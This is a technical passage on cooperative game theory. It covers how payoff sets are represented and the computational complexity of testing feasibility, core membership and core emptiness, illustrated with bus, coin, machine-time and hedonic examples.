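We can also describe a set with flat faces by a list of inequalities in the players' payoffs, without mentioning the goods. With such a list, we could check whether a vector is in the set by simple arithmetic, but the list may be far longer than the production data. Martínez Mori and Toriello illustrate this with a game that has one resource. Every player owns one unit of it, and one unit of any good takes one unit of the resource. Each good j has a number tⱼ greater than 1, and player i values the good at tⱼ to the power i. If the numbers are 2, 3 and 4, player 1 values the goods at 2, 3 and 4, player 2 at 4, 9 and 16, and player 3 at 8, 27 and 64.

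If the players spend everything on one good, their payoffs form a single point. Dividing the whole budget among several goods gives a mixture of these points, and all the mixtures together form a cyclic polytope. McMullen proved in 1970 that no polytope with the same dimension and number of corners has more facets (flat boundary faces), and each facet needs its own inequality. With 60 goods, the grand coalition's polytope has 116 facets for three players, 1,710 for four, and about 460 billion for 30. The 30-player game has only 1,800 valuations, each at most 54 digits long if the tⱼ are the whole numbers from 2 to 61.

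However, V(S) also includes every vector below this polytope. All the players prefer the good with the highest tⱼ, so spending the whole budget on it gives each of them the highest possible payoff. V(S) is therefore everything at or below a single vector, which can be described with one inequality per member. The example shows that the set of payoffs from plans that use the whole budget can have a complicated shape, but not that V(S) can.

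Other games do require a huge number of inequalities for V(S) itself. Suppose each pair of players has one hour of machine time that only those two can use, and they can divide it in any way. A player's utility is the number of hours they get. With three players, there are three hours in total. Each player can get at most 2, each pair at most 3, and all three together at most 3.

All seven limits are necessary. Without the limit for a and b, for example, (2,2,−1) would pass the test, although a and b would need four hours. With n players, every group has a limit equal to the number of hours that at least one member can use, and no limit follows from the others. Describing V(N) for 30 players therefore takes 1,073,741,823 inequalities. The same situation can be written as an NTU linear production game with 435 resources, one for each pair's hour, and 870 goods, one for each player's use of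 each hour. A linear program can use these data to test whether a vector is in V(N), without listing the inequalities.

### Comparing the notations

None of these notations can describe every feasible set exactly. In the earlier example of two people dividing €100, the feasible set is bounded by a quarter circle of radius 10, which they can only approximate. Finite lists approximate the curve with steps, and linear constraints use flat faces, which are usually more accurate for the same amount of data. If we list eleven vectors at equal distances along the arc, the steps between them are up to 1.56 high, while straight lines between the same points stay within about 0.03 of the arc.

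The table assumes that S is given and that, for a TU game with constraints, we can compute v(S) in polynomial time.

| Notation | Games it can describe | Length | Deciding whether a vector is in V(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of best vectors | Comprehensive games with finitely many best vectors for each coalition | At least 2ⁿ − 1 vectors | One comparison for each vector listed for S |
| Synergy vectors | Superadditive games with finitely many vectors for each coalition | One entry for each player and each synergy vector | NP-complete |
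| TU game with mixed-integer constraints | All TU games and many NTU games, but not the three-player game | The TU game plus one set of constraints | Polynomial without whole-number variables, NP-complete with them |
| Rules that offer vectors | Games with finitely many vectors for each coalition | Short if a few rules cover many coalitions, exponential at worst | NP-complete |
| Hedonic coalition nets | All hedonic games | n(n − 1) rules if players judge partners separately, exponential at worst | Polynomial if S forms as one coalition, NP-complete for V(N) with all partitions |
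| Answer set programs | Games over a finite set of alternatives | Depends on how easily rules capture the structure | NP-hard |
| NTU linear production games | Games in which coalitions make divisible public goods from pooled resources | One number for each resource and good, each player and resource, and each player and good | Polynomial, by linear programming |

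## Testing whether a payoff vector is feasible

The core contains only payoff vectors in V(N), the set that the grand coalition can achieve, so any test for the core must check whether a vector lies in V(N). For example, in the games described so far, no coalition would block a proposal to give every player a payoff of a million. The proposal is outside the core only because the grand coalition cannot achieve it. The same check is needed for smaller coalitions, because a coalition can block a proposal only with payoffs that it can secure.

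### Adding up payoffs in a TU game

In a TU game, x is feasible for the grand coalition exactly when x(N) ≤ v(N). If we know v(N), we only have to add up the payoffs and compare the total with v(N). The four-player graph game from the section on transferable utility has v(N) = 9, so (3,3,2,1) is feasible and (3,3,3,1) is not. We can compute v(N) in polynomial time from graphs, MC-nets and weighted votes, so the test is in P for these notations.

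With a synergy list, finding v(N) is a packing problem, in which we choose non-overlapping listed coalitions to make their total worth as large as possible. In the earlier game built from groups of three, the vector that gives every player 1 is feasible exactly when an exact cover exists, so testing feasibility is NP-hard. It is NP-complete because a split of the players into coalitions serves as a certificate. Conitzer and Sandholm regard this as a drawback of their notation, but a natural one, since working out what a group can achieve is often hard in practice too.

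If no listed coalition has more than two members, the best split of the players is a maximum-weight matching in a graph, which an algorithm Edmonds published in 1965 finds in polynomial time. The problem becomes NP-complete once coalitions of three are allowed.

A split can prove that x is feasible, but not that it is infeasible. But in the wider class of notations that Greco and colleagues study, a short certificate for the exact value of v(N) shows whether x is feasible. A problem with short certificates for both answers cannot be NP-complete unless NP equals coNP.

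### Matching a vector against a list

In an NTU game, whether a payoff vector is feasible depends on what each player gets, not just on the total. If the game is given as a list of the best vectors for each coalition, a proposed vector is feasible when some vector in the coalition's list gives every player at least as much. Checking m vectors for n players takes at most mn comparisons. Conitzer and Sandholm suggest that such a list could come from records of which coalitions formed in the past and what their members earned. A stable agreement should then leave no group preferring an earlier arrangement.

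If the list contains only synergy vectors, we have to assemble the proposal from entries for disjoint coalitions. The example in the previous section had the entries (3,1) and (1,3) for ab, (4,1) for bc, (2,2) for cd, and 0 for each player alone. Suppose players can throw utility away, and we want to test (2,2,1,0). We can cross out every entry that gives some member less than the proposal does. This removes both entries for ab and the entry for a alone. No remaining entry includes a, so the vector is infeasible, although its payoffs total only 5 and the grand coalition can reach 8.

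For (2,1,1,1), the remaining entries are (3,1) for ab, (4,1) for bc and (2,2) for cd. The coalitions ab and cd together include each player exactly once, so the vector is feasible.

After the crossing out, the payoffs no longer matter, and the remaining problem is to partition the players into coalitions that still have an entry. If those coalitions have at most two members each, this is again a matching problem and easy to solve. If they can have three members, it is exact cover by 3-sets, so the test is NP-complete.

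### Searching for a production plan

In an NTU linear production game, we can test in polynomial time whether a payoff vector is feasible by using linear programming to look for a suitable production plan. Martínez Mori and Toriello describe the feasible set as the projection of a polyhedron, a set defined by linear inequalities. These inequalities involve both the plan and the payoffs, and the projection keeps only the payoffs.

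When no plan exists, linear programming also provides a short proof of this. In the example with three bus riders, one bus an hour costs $1 on line A and a third of a dollar on line B. The cost of any plan in dollars is therefore two thirds of the number of buses on A plus one third of the total number of buses. The vector (2,7,7) requires at least two buses on A and seven in total, so any plan for it costs at least 4/3 + 7/3, or about $3.67, but the riders have only $3.

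The same argument shows that every feasible vector satisfies 2u₁ + u₂ ≤ 9, where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs of riders 1 and 2. By Farkas's lemma, every infeasible vector in a game of this kind violates some inequality that we can derive this way, so we can test a vector without listing all the inequalities. The full list would be enormous in the machine-time example from the previous section, but solving a linear program gives us either a suitable division of the machine time or an inequality that the proposal violates.

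### Whole numbers and the coin example

This method doesn't work for indivisible goods, because a linear program's solution may include half a coin. Greco and colleagues illustrate the problem with three brothers, Tim, John and Jim, who are 10, 8 and 5 years old. They have saved 790 cents in a shared money box: 100 one-cent coins, 70 two-cent coins, 50 five-cent coins and 30 ten-cent coins. Their mother decides that Tim must get at least 10/8 of John's share, and John at least 8/5 of Jim's.

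The payoff vector (400, 240, 150), in the order Tim, John, Jim, is feasible. It satisfies the rule that Tim gets at least 300 cents and John at least 240. We also need a way to make up these amounts from the coins. There are twelve auxiliary variables, one for each brother and type of coin, and the following values work.

| | 1 cent | 2 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents | Total in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
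| Tim | 0 | 70 | 40 | 6 | 400 |
| John | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 240 |
| Jim | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 150 |
| All three | 100 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 790 |

This table is a certificate of feasibility, and anyone can check it by adding up the rows and columns. The vector (390, 240, 160) has no certificate because John would need 256 cents. The vector (400.5, 240.5, 149) follows the mother's rule, but it has no certificate either because it requires half-cents.

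Here we do not have to search through the roughly 8.7 trillion ways to hand out the coins. We can give the ten-cent coins, one at a time, to any brother who is still owed at least 10 cents, and then do the same with the fives and the twos. The brothers are owed enough in total that one of them can always take the next coin, and the 100 one-cent coins make up the remainder. Every division into whole cents that follows the mother's rule is therefore feasible.

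The problem can be much harder without so much small change. Suppose two brothers inherit 40 stamps of different values and want to know whether each can have exactly half the total value. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. One method has a running time that grows with the number of stamps times their total value. It works well for ordinary stamps, but like trial division, it takes exponential time relative to the number of digits in the values. In the notation based on rules that offer vectors, if each rule offers a stamp's value to one brother or the other, testing whether an equal division is feasible also means solving the partition problem.

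For a TU game with constraints, Greco and colleagues test a vector for the grand coalition by comparing its total with v(N), substituting the payoffs into the constraints, and looking for values of the auxiliary variables that satisfy them. If v(N) is easy to compute, the difficulty depends on the auxiliary variables. If none of them has to be a whole number, finding their values is at most a linear program, so the test is in P. Requiring the payoffs to be whole numbers adds no difficulty, because they are given and can be checked directly. For a smaller coalition, the payoffs of the players outside it are unknown. If those payoffs have to be whole numbers, they can make the test as hard as whole-number auxiliary variables can.

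With whole-number auxiliary variables, the test is NP-complete. The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Each variable is 1 for true and 0 for false, so the condition "p or q or not r" becomes p + q + (1 − r) ≥ 1. These constraints do not involve the players' payoffs. If the conditions can all hold together, every vector whose total is at most v(N) is feasible, and otherwise no vector is.

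### Efficient and individually rational vectors

A feasible vector is efficient if no other feasible vector gives every player more. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what they could get alone. These properties differ in the bus example. Acting alone, rider 1 could run one bus an hour on line A, and each of the other two riders could run three on line B.

| Payoffs to riders 1, 2, 3 | Feasible | Efficient | Individually rational |
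|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 7, 7) | no | – | yes |
| (1, 6, 6) | yes | no | yes |
| (0.5, 8, 8) | yes | yes | no |
| (1, 7, 7) | yes | yes | yes |

In a TU game, a feasible vector is efficient when x(N) = v(N), and checking individual rationality takes one comparison per player. In an NTU game with linear constraints, we can test efficiency by finding the largest amount t that we can add to every player's payoff. The vector is efficient if t is 0. For (1,6,6), t is 1/3, because the riders could run 4/3 buses an hour on A and 5 on B. This plan costs exactly $3 and gives them (4/3, 19/3, 19/3).

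Greco and colleagues use the same idea for constrained games. To test efficiency, they add the requirement that every player get more than the proposed vector gives and check whether the new system has a solution. To test individual rationality, they check for each player i whether the constraints allow i a payoff higher than the proposed one but no higher than v({i}). The vector passes both tests if none of these systems has a solution.

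A solution to one of these systems is a certificate that the vector fails, so testing efficiency and testing individual rationality are in coNP, while testing feasibility is in NP. Testing all three properties together is in DP, the class of problems that ask whether an NP question and a coNP question both have the answer "yes". If v(S) is easy to compute, the tests for the grand coalition belong to the following classes.

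| Variables that must be whole numbers | Feasible | Efficient | Individually rational | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | P | P | P |
| Payoffs only | P | coNP | coNP | coNP |
| Auxiliary variables, with or without payoffs | NP | coNP | coNP | DP |

Whole-number payoffs make the second and third tests harder because these tests search for new payoffs instead of checking given ones.

Checking that the brothers' division is efficient requires no search. They always hand out all the coins, so one brother can gain only if another loses. For individual rationality, suppose that a brother acting alone would get nothing. The mother's rule guarantees Tim at least 344 cents in any division, so a payoff of 0 violates the constraints and V({Tim}) is empty. Greco and colleagues treat individual rationality as satisfied in such cases, because the constraints already force the player's payoff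 above what that player could earn alone.

### How many digits a certificate needs

A problem is in NP only if every yes instance has a certificate of polynomial length. The table of coins is short because none of its entries exceeds 100. But other certificates contain real numbers, such as hours of machine time, which can have infinitely many digits, and even whole numbers can have too many. So to place a feasibility test in NP, we have to show that whenever a solution exists, there is one with a polynomial number of digits.

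If linear constraints with whole-number or fractional coefficients have a solution, they have one whose values are fractions with a limited number of digits. We can find it by turning some of the inequalities into equations and solving those. Each unknown is then a ratio of two determinants, which are numbers computed from the coefficients. With 100 unknowns and whole-number coefficients no larger than 1,024, neither determinant has more than 1,333 binary digits. A similar result holds when some unknowns must be whole numbers. Greco and colleagues rely on these results, so they do not have to assume a limit on the number of digits in the unknown payoffs.

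This guarantee does not hold for nonlinear constraints. Suppose there are 40 whole-number variables, the first of which must be at least 2, and each of the others must be at least the square of the one before it. The constraints fit on one page and clearly have a solution, but in every solution the last variable has at least 549 billion binary digits.

The proposed payoffs need a finite description too. In the earlier example of two people dividing €100, an equal division gives each person a payoff of √50, which has infinitely many decimal places. Rounding both payoffs down to 7.07 makes the vector feasible but not efficient, while rounding them up to 7.08 makes it infeasible.

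## Testing whether a payoff vector is in the core

A payoff vector x is in the core if the grand coalition can achieve it and none of the 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions blocks it. The previous section covered how to test the first condition. To test the second in a TU game, we only need to find the coalition S with the largest excess, v(S) − x(S). If that excess is zero or less, no coalition blocks x.

In the earlier graph game, with weights 4 on ab, 1 on ac, 3 on bc, 2 on bd and −1 on cd, the grand coalition is worth 9. The vector (3,1,4,1) is feasible, and every single player and every pair gets at least its worth. But a, b and d are worth 6 together and get only 5, so they block the vector.

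With a full table of worths, finding the largest excess takes one pass through the table. The test is also easy for weighted voting games, which are given without a table. Suppose the grand coalition reaches the quota and a vector divides its worth of 1, with no negative payoffs. The vector is in the core exactly when every player with a positive payoff is a veto player, meaning that the others cannot reach the quota without that player. If the others can win without a player who has a positive payoff, they block the vector, because together they get less than 1 and could get 1 on their own. If only veto players have positive payoffs, every winning coalition contains all of them and already gets the full 1. Checking this condition takes at most n additions.

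### Checking only the listed coalitions

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if a game is represented as a list of synergies, we only need to check the listed coalitions to see whether any coalition blocks a payoff vector.

Suppose an unlisted coalition C blocks x in a TU game. The worth of C is the total worth of some listed coalitions C₁, …, Cᵣ that partition it, and this total is more than x(C). Since the payoffs to these coalitions add up to x(C), at least one Cᵢ gets less than its worth and therefore blocks x.

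The proof for NTU games is shorter. If C blocks a proposal, it does so with a vector that joins listed vectors for C₁, …, Cᵣ. Every member of C gains, including those in C₁, so C₁ blocks the proposal with its own listed vector.

In an earlier example, the listed values were 0 for each of a, b, c and d, 5 for ab, 6 for bc, 4 for cd and 7 for abc, and the grand coalition was worth 9. Under the proposal (2,3,3,1), ab gets 5, bc gets 6, cd gets 4 and abc gets 8. No listed coalition blocks the proposal, so none of the 15 coalitions does. Checking only the listed pairs is not enough for graphs, because the weights of overlapping pairs add up. In the graph game above, neither ab nor bd blocks (3,1,4,1), but abd does.

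These lemmas cover only blocking, and feasibility is still hard to test from a synergy list. In the game built from groups of three, no coalition blocks the proposal that gives everyone 1, because each listed group gets exactly its worth. The proposal is therefore in the core exactly when it is feasible, so testing core membership from a synergy list is also NP-complete. A short certificate can show that a payoff vector is in the core here, whereas for most other notations the short certificate shows that it is not.

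### Finding the largest excess with a minimum cut

For graphs without negative weights, Deng and Papadimitriou turn the test into a network flow problem: can we divide the weight of every edge between its two ends so that each player i receives at most xᵢ? If we can, the members of any coalition S receive the whole weight of the edges inside S, so x(S) is at least v(S) and S does not block.

To find such a division, we build a network with a source, a sink, one node for each edge of the graph and one for each player. A pipe leads from the source to each edge's node, with a capacity equal to the edge's weight. Pipes of unlimited capacity lead from each edge's node to the nodes of the two players that the edge joins, and a pipe of capacity xᵢ leads from each player i to the sink. If the payoffs add up to v(N), x is in the core exactly when a flow of size v(N) can pass from the source to the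 sink.

Suppose we remove the edge cd from the example, so that the grand coalition is worth 10. For the vector (4,3,2,1), we can give 3 of ab's weight to a and 1 to b, all of ac's weight to a, 1 of bc's to b and 2 to c, and 1 of bd's to each end. This division proves that the vector is in the core. For (3,1,5,1), the largest flow is 9, so the vector is not in the core. The edges ab and bd have a total weight of 6, but their ends, a, b and d, can receive only 5.

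A flow that falls short always identifies a blocking coalition. The largest flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes whose removal cuts the source off from the sink. For any coalition S, one such set consists of the pipes from its members to the sink and the pipes from the source to every edge that is not inside S. Their total capacity is x(S) + v(N) − v(S), which is smallest for the coalition with the largest excess. With 100 players and an edge between every two, the network has 14,950 pipes, while there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ coalitions.

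Graphs without negative weights give convex games, and the test is easy for any convex game if we have a worth oracle. We can find the largest excess by minimising a submodular function, one with diminishing returns, and Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver published a polynomial-time method for this in 1981. For some games with dividends for groups of up to k players, Tiwary and colleagues give a simpler test, a single linear program whose size is proportional to the length of the input. Their method covers every convex game with k = 3.

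### Negative weights

The flow method does not work when some edges have negative weights. Deng and Papadimitriou prove that the test is then coNP-complete, even when the vector is the Shapley value. The Shapley value gives each player half the weight of their edges, so a coalition S gets v(S) plus half the weight of the cut between S and the other players. The excess of S is therefore minus half the weight of that cut, and the Shapley value is in the core exactly when the graph has no negative cut.

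Deng and Papadimitriou show that negative cuts are hard to find by reducing from maximum cut, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a graph with non-negative weights has a cut of total weight above K. They reverse the sign of every weight and add two nodes, s and t. Let n be the number of nodes in the original graph and C the sum of its original weights. They connect both s and t to every original node with edges of weight C, and connect s to t with an edge of weight K − nC.

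If a cut leaves s and t on the same side, at least one old node is on the other side. The cut then includes at least two edges of weight C, and the negative edges cannot outweigh them. If a cut separates s from t, it includes exactly one edge of weight C for each old node. These add up to nC, so the cut's total weight is K minus the original weight of the old edges in it. This total is negative exactly when the old edges form a cut of weight above K.

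The test is easier on graphs with a simple shape, such as trees. On a tree, we can work from the outermost players inwards. For each player, we record the largest excess of any coalition drawn from that player and everyone further out, once with the player included and once without. Each step uses only the values recorded for the player's outer neighbours, and the method works even with negative weights. Greco and colleagues credit Ieong and Shoham with showing that the test takes polynomial time on all graphs of bounded treewidth, which resemble trees in a precise sense. The result also covers MC-nets if we draw an edge between any two players who appear in the same rule and the resulting graph has bounded treewidth.

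A similar pattern holds for minimum-cost spanning tree games, in which players need to connect to a common source, such as houses to a water main. A division of the cost is in the core if no coalition pays more than it would cost to connect its members on their own. *Core stability recognition for minimum-cost spanning tree games* (2026) shows that testing this is hard even if each connection costs 0 or 1 and each player pays 0 or 1. But if removing r connections would leave a network without loops, we can shrink the network to a size proportional to r without changing the answer.

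### From unsatisfiable formulas to the core

Greco and colleagues give a short proof that testing core membership can be hard even when every coalition's worth is easy to compute. They start from the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true.

A formula can be turned into a game with one player for each variable and two extra players, w and e. A coalition that contains w but not e represents an assignment in which the variables whose players belong to it are true and the others are false. The coalition is worth 1 if this assignment makes the formula true. The grand coalition is also worth 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. The payoff vector to test gives 1 to e and 0 to everyone else.

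If some values make the formula true, the corresponding coalition is worth 1. It gets 0 because it does not include e, so it blocks the proposal. Any coalition that blocks the proposal must be worth 1 and get 0, so it cannot include e and must correspond to values that make the formula true. The proposal is therefore in the core exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

The formula "p or q, but not both" gives a game with players p, q, w and e, in which the coalitions pw and qw are worth 1. Either coalition blocks the proposal. Adding the condition that p and q have the same truth value makes the formula unsatisfiable. Only the grand coalition is then worth anything, so the proposal is in the core. With 100 variables, the same construction gives a game with 102 players and 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions that might block.

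Computing a coalition's worth in this game only requires evaluating the formula for given values, so the test is hard only because there are so many coalitions. Since the test is also in coNP, it is coNP-complete.

The game is cohesive because every coalition worth 1 contains player w, so no split of the players can be worth more than 1 in total. Earlier proofs, including Deng and Papadimitriou's, used games that were not always cohesive. However, the game is not superadditive. In the example, the coalition pw is worth 1, but adding q reduces its worth to 0.

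The test can also be hard for superadditive games. Fang and colleagues proved in 2001 that the test is coNP-complete for flow games, in which each player owns a pipe and a coalition is worth the largest flow it can send through its own pipes. These games are superadditive because two separate coalitions that merge can still send both their flows.

### Searching for a coalition and a vector

To show that a proposed payoff vector is not in the core of an NTU game, we have to find a coalition S and a vector in V(S) that gives every member of S more than the proposal does. Knowing the coalition's total payoff is not enough to determine whether it blocks. The search space is much larger than in a TU game, since V(S) may contain infinitely many vectors, but the problem is not necessarily in a harder complexity class.

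Deciding whether some coalition blocks is still in NP if membership in V(S) is easy to test, because a certificate can contain both the coalition and the vector it uses to block. If the feasibility test itself needs a certificate, we can include that too, since a single guess can supply the coalition, the vector and the proof of feasibility. The problem would be harder if the coalition had to be able to respond to every possible move by the others.

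For TU games with constraints, Greco and colleagues add an inequality for each member of S that requires the member's new payoff to exceed the proposed one, and another that limits the total of the new payoffs to v(S). Coalition S blocks exactly when the enlarged system has a solution. The limit on digits from the previous section keeps the certificate short.

### When feasibility is hard as well

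If the constraints contain auxiliary integer variables, testing core membership requires checking that the proposal is feasible, which is in NP, and that no coalition blocks it, which is in coNP. The problem is therefore in DP (D for "difference"), the class of sets formed by removing one NP set from another. Here, we remove the blocked vectors from the feasible ones.

Greco and colleagues prove that the problem is DP-complete using two formulas with no variables in common. They build the game described above from the first formula, with the same proposal, and write the second as constraints on auxiliary variables, as in the hardness proof for feasibility. These constraints leave the game unchanged if the second formula is satisfiable, and otherwise make every payoff vector infeasible. The proposal is therefore in the core exactly when the first formula is unsatisfiable and the second is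 satisfiable.

Unless NP equals coNP, neither answer to a DP-complete problem always has a short certificate. A "yes" requires a proof that no coalition blocks. A blocking coalition proves a "no", but a proposal can also fail because it is infeasible, which may have no short proof. Still, DP is only a small step beyond NP and coNP, because we can solve a problem in DP by running a program for NP problems twice, once to look for a solution to the constraints and once to look for a blocking coalition. If the proposal comes with a proof of feasibility, such as a table showing who gets which coins, we need only the second run.

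The table shows how the two questions combine. In the first four rows, we assume that we can compute the worths in polynomial time. The last column of these rows contains Greco and colleagues' results.

| Game | Is the vector feasible? | Does no coalition block it? | Is it in the core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TU game | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Constraints without whole-number variables | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
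| Constraints with whole-number payoffs only | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Constraints with auxiliary whole-number variables | NP-complete | coNP-complete | DP-complete |
| Synergy list, TU or NTU | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |

### Public goods from a single resource

The hardness results so far rely on complicated worths or constraints. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* shows that testing core membership is coNP-complete even in a very simple kind of public goods game. There is one resource, every player owns one unit of it, and producing one unit of any good takes one unit of the resource. No player dislikes any good, which guarantees that the core is not empty. The payoff vector being tested gives every player 1.

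The proof starts from three-dimensional matching, an NP-complete problem. Suppose an airline has two pilots, two navigators and two mechanics, and a list of three acceptable crews, each with one person from each profession. The question is whether two of the crews together include each of the six people exactly once.

To turn this into a game, we create nine players, one for each person and one for each crew. There is one good for each crew and one general good. Each player's payoff per unit of a good is as follows.

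| | Crew good, own crew | Crew good, other crew | General good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1/7, or about 0.143 | 13/112, or about 0.116 | 1/9, or about 0.111 |
| Crew | 2/7, or about 0.286 | 0 | 1/9, or about 0.111 |

A person's "own crew" is any crew on the list that includes them. If all nine players spend their units on the general good, everyone gets 1, so the proposal is feasible.

Now suppose two crews together include all six people. The six people and these two crews can form a coalition with eight units and spend four on each crew's good. Each crew gets 8/7, or about 1.14. Each person gets 4/7 from their own crew's good and about 0.46 from the other, for a total of about 1.04. Every member gets more than 1, so the coalition blocks the proposal.

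No other kind of coalition can block. Crews alone have too few units. A person gets at most 1/7 from each unit, so a coalition that includes people needs more than seven units, and therefore at least eight members, to give a person more than 1. There are only six people, so at least two members must be crews. The coalition cannot include all three crews, because even nine units can give them no more than 3 in total. It therefore consists of all six people and two crews.

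These two crews must include everyone. If the coalition spent all eight units on the two crews' goods, a person in neither crew would get only about 0.93. Giving that person more than 1 would require moving more than 2.6 units to the third crew's good, but the two crews can give up less than one unit if both are to keep more than 1. The proof for larger numbers of people and crews uses the same steps with adjusted payoffs.

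Some core vectors may still be easy to recognise. The proposal in this proof depends on all the players spending their whole budget on a good that each likes only a little. Martínez Mori and Toriello conjecture that a stronger result holds for every core vector. They also conclude that public planners may be unable to certify that no group could do better on its own, and that groups may not notice when they could.

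### A program for the best objection

Hard problems can often be solved for moderately large inputs. Martínez Mori and Toriello write the search for a blocking coalition as a mixed-integer program so they can use standard optimisation software. The program maximises the smallest gain over the proposal that a coalition can give any of its members.

Write p for the proposed payoff vector. The variable yᵢ is 1 if player i belongs to the coalition and 0 otherwise, x is the coalition's production plan, u contains the payoffs from this plan, and ε is the smallest gain of any member. The production matrix A, the resources bⁱ and the valuations vⁱ are as before. The program maximises ε under these conditions:

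| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| y₁ + … + yₙ ≥ 1 | The coalition has at least one member |
| Ax ≤ y₁b¹ + … + yₙbⁿ | The plan uses only the members' resources |
| uᵢ ≤ vⁱ · x for every player i | No payoff exceeds what the plan provides |
| ε ≤ uᵢ − pᵢyᵢ + M(1 − yᵢ) for every player i | Every member gains at least ε |
| x ≥ 0 | The plan contains no negative amounts |
| yᵢ is 0 or 1 for every player i | Each player is either in the coalition or out |

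The fourth condition has to apply to members only. If yᵢ is 1, the last term disappears and the condition becomes ε ≤ uᵢ − pᵢ, so ε can be at most player i's gain. If yᵢ is 0, the condition becomes ε ≤ uᵢ + M, where M is a large fixed number, so an outsider's payoff does not effectively limit ε.

In the example with three bus riders, suppose the proposal is to spend all the money on line A, which gives every rider a payoff of 3. Riders 2 and 3 together have $2, enough for six buses an hour on line B. The program therefore sets y to (0,1,1), x to (0,6), and the payoffs of riders 2 and 3 to 6 each. The best ε is 3, so these two riders block the proposal.

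The best ε is never negative for a feasible proposal, because the grand coalition can choose the proposal itself and get an ε of 0. A feasible proposal is in the core exactly when the best ε is 0. For example, the riders could spend $1.20 on line A and $1.80 on line B, with payoffs of (1.2, 6.6, 6.6). Riders 2 and 3 would get only 6 each if they left together, and rider 1 would get only 1 alone, so the best ε is 0.

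A very large M can cause rounding errors, so Martínez Mori and Toriello recommend software that can switch conditions on and off directly. They also tried measuring each gain as a ratio. Riders 2 and 3 would double their payoffs by leaving, so each has a ratio of 2. A coalition blocks when every member's ratio is above 1. This version found more varied blocking coalitions in their tests.

They applied it to a version of the Chicago bus game in which the players are the city's 77 community areas instead of individual riders, again with 499 lines. These players can form about 1.5 × 10²³ coalitions. On a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per plan, the software always found the best objection to plans designed to help the worst-off area. For plans designed to maximise total ridership, it sometimes stopped with a gap of up to 30% between the best objection it had found and its upper bound on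 how good an objection could be.

One blocking coalition is enough to prove that a proposal is outside the core, so a search can prove this without checking every coalition. To find candidates quickly, Martínez Mori and Toriello take one bus line at a time, rank the areas by how much they value it, and consider the top area, the top two, the top three and so on. This gives at most 38,423 coalitions. Proving that a proposal is in the core is harder, because the software has to rule out every possible blocking coalition.

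### Groups of friends in hedonic games

In a hedonic game, the proposal is a partition of the players. A partition is always feasible, so the test only has to check whether some coalition blocks it. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On Core Membership Testing for Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, prove that this test is coNP-complete when preferences are additive, meaning that each player gives every other player a number and judges a coalition by the sum of its members' numbers.

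The proof uses a simple kind of additive preference. Each player counts every other player as either a friend, worth 1, or an enemy, worth −n, where n is the number of players. One enemy therefore outweighs all possible friends, so a player will join only groups made up entirely of friends, and prefers larger ones.

Sung and Dimitrov start with the clique problem, the search for K mutual friends in a network. They make K − 1 copies of the network. All the copies of one person are friends with each other, while copies of two different people are friends only if they are in the same copy of the network and the two people are friends in the original. The proposal puts all the copies of each person together in a group of K − 1 mutual friends.

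A blocking coalition must therefore contain at least K mutual friends. If the original network contains K mutual friends, they can leave together in any one of the copies. Conversely, any K mutual friends in the new network must include two different people, because each person has only K − 1 copies. Those two must be in the same copy of the network, as must anyone else who is friends with both, so the whole group is a clique in the original network.

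For example, suppose a, b and c are all friends with each other, d is friends only with c, and K is 3. There are two copies of this group, and the proposal pairs each person with their double. In the first copy, a, b and c would each prefer to be together, because each would have two friends instead of one, so they block the proposal.

The test is easy in Ballester's notation, in which players list only the coalitions they like at least as much as being alone. If the proposal leaves someone worse off than alone, that player blocks it. Otherwise, every member of a blocking coalition must have listed it, so we only have to check the listed coalitions.

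### When some members only break even

So far, a coalition could block only if every member gained. If we instead let a coalition block when at least one member gains and none loses, the vectors that no coalition can block form the strong core, also called the strict core. The ordinary core is often called the weak core to distinguish it from the strong core.

The two cores are the same in a TU game, because a member who gains can share the gain with everyone else in the coalition. Without transfers they can differ. Suppose x and z each want to share a flat with y but refuse to live with each other, and y likes both equally. If x and y live together, z would gain by moving in with y, but y would be no better or worse off. The partition into xy and z is therefore in the ordinary core but not in the strong core. The same is true of the partition into yz and x, and the strong core is empty.

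The strong core is the better guide if a small favour or payment would persuade y to move. If moving takes some effort, y has no reason to go, and the definition that requires every member to gain fits better. Martínez Mori and Toriello note that this requirement is standard for NTU games.

The computational results change little. The lemma for synergy lists still holds for NTU games. If an unlisted coalition blocks in the new sense, the listed part that contains a member who gains also blocks, because nobody in that part loses. For TU games with constraints, we replace the requirement that every member gain with the requirements that no member lose and that the members' total payoff rise. The search for a blocking coalition is still in NP.

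We can also make blocking harder, for example by requiring a coalition's excess to exceed a fixed amount that represents what it loses by leaving. Deng and Papadimitriou show that this version of the test is still coNP-complete for graph games.

Limiting which coalitions can form helps more. If only coalitions of up to three players can form, a game with 100 players has just 166,750 coalitions to check. In a TU game, we can compute each coalition's excess directly if its worth is easy to find. In an NTU linear production game, we can solve one linear program per coalition to find the largest gain that the coalition could guarantee all its members.

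## Deciding whether the core is empty

If one payoff vector fails the core test, another may still pass, and trying them all is impossible because payoffs can be any real numbers. In a TU game, whether the core is empty depends on the smallest total payoff that would satisfy every coalition.

### The smallest stable total

We can decide whether the core is empty by solving a linear program with one variable for each player's payoff. The program minimises x₁ + … + xₙ subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S other than N. The core is non-empty exactly when the minimum is at most v(N). If the minimum is below v(N), the players can give the surplus to anyone, and every coalition S will still receive at least v(S).

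In the three-player game with transfers, the minimum is 4.5, as shown earlier, but the grand coalition is worth only 3, so the core is empty.

Greco and colleagues give an example in which the pairs have different worths. Single players are worth 0, ab is worth 20, ac 30, bc 40, and all three players together 42. If each letter also stands for that player's payoff, adding the three inequalities for the pairs gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≥ 90. A stable vector therefore needs a total of at least 45, but only 42 is available, so the core is empty. If the grand coalition were worth 45, the core would contain (5, 15, 25), which gives each pair exactly its worth.

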